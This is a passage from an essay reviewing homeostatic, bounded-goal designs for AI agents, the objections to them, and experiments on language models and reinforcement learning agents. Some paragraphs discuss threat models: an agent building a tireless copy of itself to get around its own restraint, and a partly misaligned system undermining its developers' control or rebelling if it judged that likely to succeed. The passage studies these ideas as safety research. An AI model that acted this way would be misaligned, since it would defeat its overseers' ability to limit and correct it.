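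Byrnes compares this to a person who can't concentrate at work and takes a stimulant. Byrnes thinks replacing laziness with competing objectives doesn't help, because the agent can pursue another objective, such as having lunch, while the copy builds the fortress. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the general argument and concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", because a satisficer might find it just as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do the job itself.

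Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and replies that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. This is a reasonable position, but it doesn't answer the objection, because some other property must still deal with the danger.

Pihlakas also denies that the agent could make the copy without losing anything. This reply has some force because the stakes are bounded. If the agent can gain at most 0.02 points from extra certainty, a copy that loses it 0.03 points through rent, supervision and risk isn't worth making. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a forum post about how a thinking process delegates work, supports this, arguing that a free-ranging sub-agent is generally counterproductive for its parent. That is a reason to supervise the copy, though, and a supervised copy can still be tireless. The losses will also tend to shrink as the agent becomes more capable, and near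 a setpoint, using slightly more resources than usual barely lowers its score.

The reply about responsibility is weaker. Pihlakas says that the main agent will be held responsible for whatever its sub-agent does, and that the law shouldn't allow anyone to release sub-agents that run amok. Liability can restrain the companies that deploy such agents, but it restrains the agent itself only if being held responsible sets back one of its own objectives, and Byrnes's agent has no such objective.

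Pihlakas's remaining replies are that no powerful agent should have only one goal, that wall-building should have diminishing returns, and that a proper sub-agent should take account of everything the main agent cares about. The main agent would often choose to build such a sub-agent. If it loses points whenever there are too many paperclips or an operator comes to harm, it loses them even when a copy is to blame, so it has a reason to give the copy those objectives. It has no such reason to make the copy lazy, because the copy's effort doesn't tire the original. The agent should therefore be more likely to pass on homeostatic restraint to a copy than laziness, which gives Pihlakas a partial answer to Byrnes.

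The answer depends on how the designer writes the objectives. Homeostasis in animals regulates the animal's own body, and an agent built on that model might have setpoints for its own battery and working hours. A copy running on a rented server uses neither, so to restrain copies as well, the objectives have to cover energy use and damage in the world, whoever causes them. Wherever the objectives leave a gap, Byrnes's fortress remains attractive to the agent.

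Pihlakas's last reply removes much of the reason for the fortress. Somebody ordered the 100 paperclips for a purpose and will probably take them away, so the agent doesn't need to keep 100 in the bin for ever. Pihlakas made a similar point about a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond. The trivial way to keep the diamond safe is to secure it so heavily that almost nobody can reach it, which is no use if authorised people need access. The reply answers the objection for paperclips, but the designer now has to describe the customer's need, which is much harder than writing down a number.

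The objection also assumes that an AI system would build a stronger version of itself if it could. Salib (2026) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, while noting that accounts of AI catastrophe typically assume it because better capabilities help with almost any goal. One reason for doubt applies to Byrnes's agent, which may not be sure it can copy its goals correctly. A powerful copy with slightly wrong goals would be a bigger threat to the paperclips than a miscount.

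Yudkowsky and Soares also predict in their supplement that restraint won't survive the training needed to make an AI system extremely capable. Developers could penalise a system for trying too hard, but *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that this would fix the problem only superficially, because a mind that pushes on the world has a simpler structure than one that pushes just the right amount. Pihlakas's agents might do a little better, since they can work hard until they reach a setpoint, but Yudkowsky and Soares count "exactly the right amount" as a complicated structure too.

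Another commenter under the essay calls the proposal "a great way" to design agents that have roughly human intelligence, act at roughly human speed and don't make many copies of themselves. The same commenter thinks humanity is probably doomed if it rushes on to superintelligence, and hopes for treaties that would keep AI near the human level. The design does seem most useful for agents with those three limits. But much depends on the limit on copying, which rules out Byrnes's scenario by assumption even though software is very easy to copy.

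### Other ways to leave an agent satisfied

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, gives its agents "aspirations". In its simplest design, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. An agent that wants three apples on average can buy one pack of three, or toss a coin between buying two packs and buying none. SatisfIA warns that the second kind of plan can be catastrophic, since an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature might gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Pihlakas's formula rules out that gamble because it penalises both outcomes heavily.

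The aspiration-based agent does better on certainty because it only has to meet its target on average. If the target is 100 paperclips and the agent gives a 1 per cent chance to having 99, a 1 per cent chance to having 101 and a 98 per cent chance to having 100, the expected number is exactly 100 and it has no reason to check. Many plans can usually meet an aspiration, so the designer can choose among them using safety criteria, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings. SatisfIA proves that its method meets the target if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The project also assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand, which excludes systems where one large neural network learns to make the decisions.

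Other alignment researchers propose satisfying AI systems whose goals are already slightly wrong. If a system wants something easy to provide, such as a high score from its grader, its developers could provide it for as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control. A system that already has nearly all it wants would then rebel only if it thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than the developers were to keep giving it what it wants. This argument is close to Pihlakas's claim about bounded stakes and has similar limits. The system may work less hard, and if it also has ambitious goals, satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones with more influence over what it does. Proponents don't expect the approach to work for systems vastly more powerful than people.

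### Threats, rivals and needs that come back

Pihlakas concedes that others could exploit a homeostatic agent if it were too cooperative. If the agent gives way whenever someone else's need is more urgent, anyone can gain by exaggerating their need. Pihlakas hopes the agent can cooperate without being naively altruistic, but doesn't say how.

An adversary could also push one of the agent's variables far out of range, for instance by creating a danger that the agent has to protect someone from. Squared penalties make large threats of this kind more effective than they would be against an agent with a linear reward, and small threats less effective. If an adversary threatens to take ten units of food from an agent at its setpoint, the agent stands to lose 100 points, whereas an agent with a linear reward of one point per unit would lose only ten. If the threat is to take a tenth of a unit,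 the homeostatic agent stands to lose 0.01 points and the linear agent 0.1.

Competition can cause problems even between agents with bounded goals. If one agent's target for a room is 18 degrees and another's is 22, the first can keep cooling the room while the second keeps heating it, indefinitely. Pihlakas suspects that groups of homeostatic agents will need a hierarchy of authority, with audits and with liability for those at the top.

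Pihlakas accepts that rivals with unbounded goals are a greater danger. A rival that reinvests everything at 10 per cent a year will have about 17 times its original resources after 30 years, while an agent that stopped at "enough" will still have what it started with. The moderate agent could treat security as a need, but how much security is enough depends on how strong the rival is. If two agents each aim to have 10 per cent more than the other, both have bounded goals at every moment, but neither ever stops growing.

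Time has a similar effect on needs that return every day. If an agent loses 100 points for each day it completely fails to supply food, it loses a million points over 10,000 days of failure. An agent that cares equally about all of those days therefore has a large stake in surviving and building up stores. Discounting reduces that stake. If each day counts for 1 per cent less than the day before, even failing forever loses only 10,000 points in total. A designer who wants the stakes to stay small has to limit how far ahead the agent cares, as well as how much it wants at any one time.

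## What have experiments shown?

The main experiment on language models told them to keep a quantity near a setpoint, without training them to do so. This measures how well a model follows the instruction. Pihlakas's safety claims need evidence from training, which researchers could get by comparing an agent trained on homeostatic rewards with one trained on ordinary rewards to see whether the first is safer or easier to correct.

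### Language models with one setpoint and with two

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models four small text-only tasks. At each step, the model saw the current numbers and the reward for its last action, then replied with one or two whole numbers for how much to consume or harvest. Each model did ten runs of every task. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the model could see all earlier steps throughout.

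- In single-objective homeostasis, the model keeps one internal level near its target while random changes push it up and down. It loses reward for straying too far in either direction.
- Multi-objective homeostasis adds a second level, independent of the first.
- In the balancing task, the model divides up to ten units a step between two goals that have diminishing returns and no setpoint.
- In the sustainability task, it harvests potatoes, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left.

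The models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Both are long superseded, but the February 2026 revision of the paper adds no others. The models also had to answer with bare numbers, so the results can't show how a model that reasons before answering would do.

Both models generally managed one setpoint but often consumed far too much of one resource when there were two. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give failure counts for each task, because they want to illustrate patterns rather than rank models, but their labels allow a rough estimate. They released annotated logs only for runs with failures, and one of their GPT-4o mini examples with two setpoints comes from the ninth sheet of its file. If each sheet holds one run, at least nine of the ten runs went wrong in some way, though some failures may have been mild.

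In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini was already 287 units above its second target by step 28. From step 31 it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by five, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. That level ended almost 11,000 above target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose first described such models as neglecting the other objective, but in this run the model kept managing it. When the other level fell to 6 below target at step 99, the model consumed exactly 6 units of the right resource and none of the other.

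They also report that models usually don't recover once they fail. This is partly because of the task, since the model can't consume a negative amount and, in the published runs, only random changes of up to about seven units a step lower a level. In one run, even perfect play from step 28 onwards would have left the level far above target, though the model could still have stopped consuming. In another run, GPT-4o mini mostly waited while random changes brought an excess down from 48 to 31 units in four steps. It then started consuming five units a step and finished 131 above target.

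In the balancing task, both models often put everything into one goal, although they were told that rewards shrink as a goal's total grows. Adding a one-sentence hint that balancing the totals earns more reward helped considerably. According to the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded with this hint and failed without it. GPT-4o mini sometimes failed even with the hint. In one run it split its ten units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and from the sixth step gave all ten to the second goal. The totals ended at 125 and 1,105.

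The model clearly failed to follow the hint, but this may not have reduced its reward much. If the reward were ln(1 + amount) for each goal, the run would score 11.8, compared with 12.8 for an even split. The model also began to drift at the second step, which fits badly with the revised paper's conclusion that failures emerged only after extended periods of correct behaviour.

Neither model did well at sustainability, but neither showed runaway behavior. One harvested too much, though it never emptied the field, and the other let the potatoes grow to the limit and then took too few. In a published run, GPT-4o mini was still harvesting two to four potatoes at a time at the end, while the stock stayed at 20.

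Pihlakas and colleagues recommend reading individual runs, because averages don't show when each failure began or which objective the model favoured. This is a sensible way to find patterns, but finding out how often they occur, or whether newer models show them less, requires counts.

### Imitation, maximisation or a plain sum?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current numbers. When confused, it may default to assuming that more is better, which they associate with reinforcement learning. Or its developers may have combined objectives by linear aggregation in training, which would favour concentrating on one. They also suggest that long repetition may push a model's internal activity into a state resembling stress or boredom.

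The published runs seem to fit imitation best. GPT-4o mini could consume any amount, so a maximising model would have had no reason to increase its consumption by five units at a time. The steady increase looks more like the continuation of a number sequence. It also made the reward worse, so the model wasn't maximising its reward. Imitation can also explain the potato harvests and a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the amounts 0 and 7 for a while, but a default to maximise doesn't explain either.

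Imitation may explain why consumption rises in all the dramatic failures. A rising sequence of consumption amounts can continue indefinitely, but a falling one has to stop at zero. A model stuck at zero would look like one that neglects an objective, and Pihlakas and colleagues also saw neglect in some runs. But imitation doesn't explain how a bad pattern starts.

Linear aggregation fits the balancing task, where each unit given to one goal is a unit less for the other, but not the task with two setpoints. In that task, resources are unlimited and the levels are independent, so a model that valued both linearly would consume as much as possible of both. If it valued each level correctly, with a penalty for excess, the sum of the two values would still be highest with both levels on target.

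*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) lists experiments that could separate these explanations. The most direct is to shorten or remove the history. A model needs only the current numbers to choose well in these tasks, so if imitation causes the failures, a model that sees only the latest state should improve. If a default to maximise causes them, they should continue. However, Pihlakas notes that a model that sees a level 300 above target might infer that it is in a runaway and carry on.

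Another proposed test is to show a fabricated history of runaway consumption to a model that has behaved correctly so far. If the model continues the pattern, that supports imitation as the explanation, but a maximiser would also consume too much. A fabricated history of steady underconsumption would separate the two explanations better, because an imitator should keep consuming too little, while a maximiser should start consuming more. Testing linear aggregation would require training two copies of the same model, one with linear and one with concave aggregation, and comparing them.

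Pihlakas and Kuriakose have not established why runaway consumption appears with two objectives and not with one. They guess that models have trouble representing several objectives at once, and Pihlakas proposes testing this by varying the number of objectives. The test would need a control, because adding a second objective also doubles the amount of numbers in the history. A task with one setpoint and one irrelevant number would show whether the extra objective causes the runaway consumption or the extra text does.

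Pihlakas has also proposed an automatic "Runaway Index", which would flag a run when the model maximises one objective for more than a set number of steps in a row, even though another action would be better for the task. The index would provide the missing counts and make newer models easy to check.

### Training agents on curved rewards

Before these experiments, Smith and colleagues had trained simple agents to see whether curved scoring functions work better than a plain sum. Their preferred function, SFELLA, joins the logarithmic and exponential curves described earlier. They tried it on four small grid worlds that other researchers had designed to test for side effects. In Doors, the agent should take a shortcut and close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of its way without jamming it into a corner. In the two bottle tasks, it carries bottles that it may drop,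 and in one of these tasks the dropped bottles break.

The agent received one reward for finishing the job and another for avoiding side effects. Smith and colleagues then judged it by a performance score that it never saw. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold method, which secures a minimum level of safety before pursuing the job. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and they repeated everything 100 times. The scores after learning were:

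| Task | Plain sum | Plain sum, safety reward × 100 | SFELLA | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.62 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

With the original rewards, SFELLA beat the plain sum on three tasks and practically tied on the fourth. During learning, it did better than the threshold method on every task except Sokoban. On the breakable bottles task, it averaged 6.54 points while learning, compared with 1.81 for the threshold method.

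But the plain sum does just as well with the safety reward multiplied by 100, and on Sokoban it then does much better than SFELLA with the original rewards. SFELLA also reaches 40 on Sokoban with its safety reward multiplied by ten. Each of these tasks can be completed safely, so the agent finds a safe way if the weight on safety is heavy enough. The curve is useful because it makes the agent less dependent on getting that weight right, but the tasks don't show that safe behaviour requires the curve.

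Results from a different task support the curve more strongly. The agent had to keep moving between food and water, and each ran down while the agent collected the other. The plain-sum agent settled on one resource to avoid the losses from moving. SFELLA and an older curved function, MORE, collected both.

Smith and colleagues then added gold, which never runs down. MORE's curve flattens towards a ceiling, so it gives little weight to gains. When gold was most valuable, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for MORE, and ended with slightly less food and water. A designer who wants an agent to earn money as well as meet its needs may prefer SFELLA, but the greater weight it gives to gold also makes its goals less bounded.

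These results don't test a setpoint, because neither function penalises excess. Smith and colleagues also tried a squared penalty for safety violations, close to the formula Pihlakas later recommended, but it did no better overall than the plain sum with the original rewards. They explain that the tasks reported changes in the number of violations, while the squared penalty has to be calculated from the current number. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well the squared formula works.

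### Grid worlds with setpoints

Pihlakas later built eight main benchmarks that do include setpoints, along with diminishing returns, renewable food, dangers and sharing. In each, an agent moves around a grid whose inner area is five by five tiles. In the Food-Drink Homeostasis benchmark, the agent earns points for eating and drinking but loses them whenever its food or water level is below a lower threshold or above an upper one.

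Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. These agents trained for about a million steps in every run, with 100 runs per benchmark. GPT-4o mini had only one run per benchmark, for budget reasons, and learned from its message history alone. For comparison, Pihlakas added an agent that moves at random and one that follows handwritten rules. In these results the layout changed between episodes:

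| Benchmark | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without a limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a setpoint | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with setpoints | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Renewable food | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
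| Food sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The DQN agents find food almost perfectly when more is always better, but do no better than chance when food has a setpoint. The same kind of agent reaches food in the first task, so poor navigation can't fully explain the failure. Keeping the layout fixed helps a little, but even then the best DQN agent scores −72.91 with a food setpoint, far below the handwritten rules.

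The totals don't separate excess from shortage, so they don't show that these agents overeat. GPT-4o mini's score with two setpoints is exactly twice its score with one, and several A2C agents got the same two scores on fixed layouts. Agents that never ate or drank would produce that pattern, so these agents may have failed by consuming too little.

The renewable-food scores are also easy to misread. The random agent scores highest because it takes a while to find the food, which lets more of it grow, and it is hard to call that sustainable behaviour. The handwritten rules score lowest in this table because they contain little about sustainability.

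The failures probably reflect this set-up more than a general weakness of reinforcement learning, because Dulberg and colleagues trained agents to hold several setpoints in their own grid world. Pihlakas points out that averages can hide rare failures, and reports cases where DQN agents did notably well in 95 per cent of runs and failed badly in the other 5 per cent.

These benchmarks can test whether an agent learns to satisfy homeostatic rewards, but not yet whether an agent that succeeds is easier to correct. Pihlakas lists corrigibility and interruptibility among the themes for future environments.

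### Does having enough make an agent share?

In the food-sharing benchmark, two agents need the same food tile, which never runs out but can feed only one agent at a time. Each agent loses points for hunger and for moving, and gains cooperation points whenever the other eats. Since Pihlakas rewards cooperation directly, a good result can't show that bounded needs produce cooperation.

Yoshida and Man removed that reward in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). In their simplest task, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step. The agent with food can either eat or pass food to its partner. The episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

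Yoshida and Man found that agents driven only by their own state did not learn to share food, even when they could see their partner's state. When Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive, meaning its distance from its healthy state, to the agent's own, the agents shared and both stayed well fed for long periods. Agents with this coupling were better at passing food when the partner was hungry if they could also see its state.

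In Yoshida and Man's formula, going hungry raises an agent's drive by about 2.94. A well-fed agent that eats is certain to stay well fed, while one that passes food takes a 10 per cent risk of hunger, an expected loss of about 0.29. Without the coupling, it gets nothing in return for passing food, so it keeps eating. With the coupling, it gains half of 2.94, or about 1.47, by feeding a hungry partner. For an agent looking one step ahead, a coupling of slightly more than a tenth would be enough to make passing food worthwhile.

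The result held in two larger worlds, including one where the agent had to carry food along a corridor to a trapped partner. Yoshida and Man also made a version in which the agent had to infer the partner's state from its outward expressions. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only perceive the partner's need, and for more than 2,000 when it had the coupling and had learned to read the expressions.

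In the other, both agents moved freely, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Each therefore stood to benefit from a helpful partner, but uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

Yoshida and Man's result limits Pihlakas's claim about cooperation. Bounded needs may remove a reason to fight over plentiful resources, but they don't give an agent a reason to help others. The designer has to add that by making other people's needs one of the agent's own objectives, which Pihlakas's scheme allows. The study also can't show whether homeostatic agents cooperate more than maximisers, because it didn't include agents with unbounded goals. An unbounded agent with a similar stake in its partner's welfare might have shared the food too.
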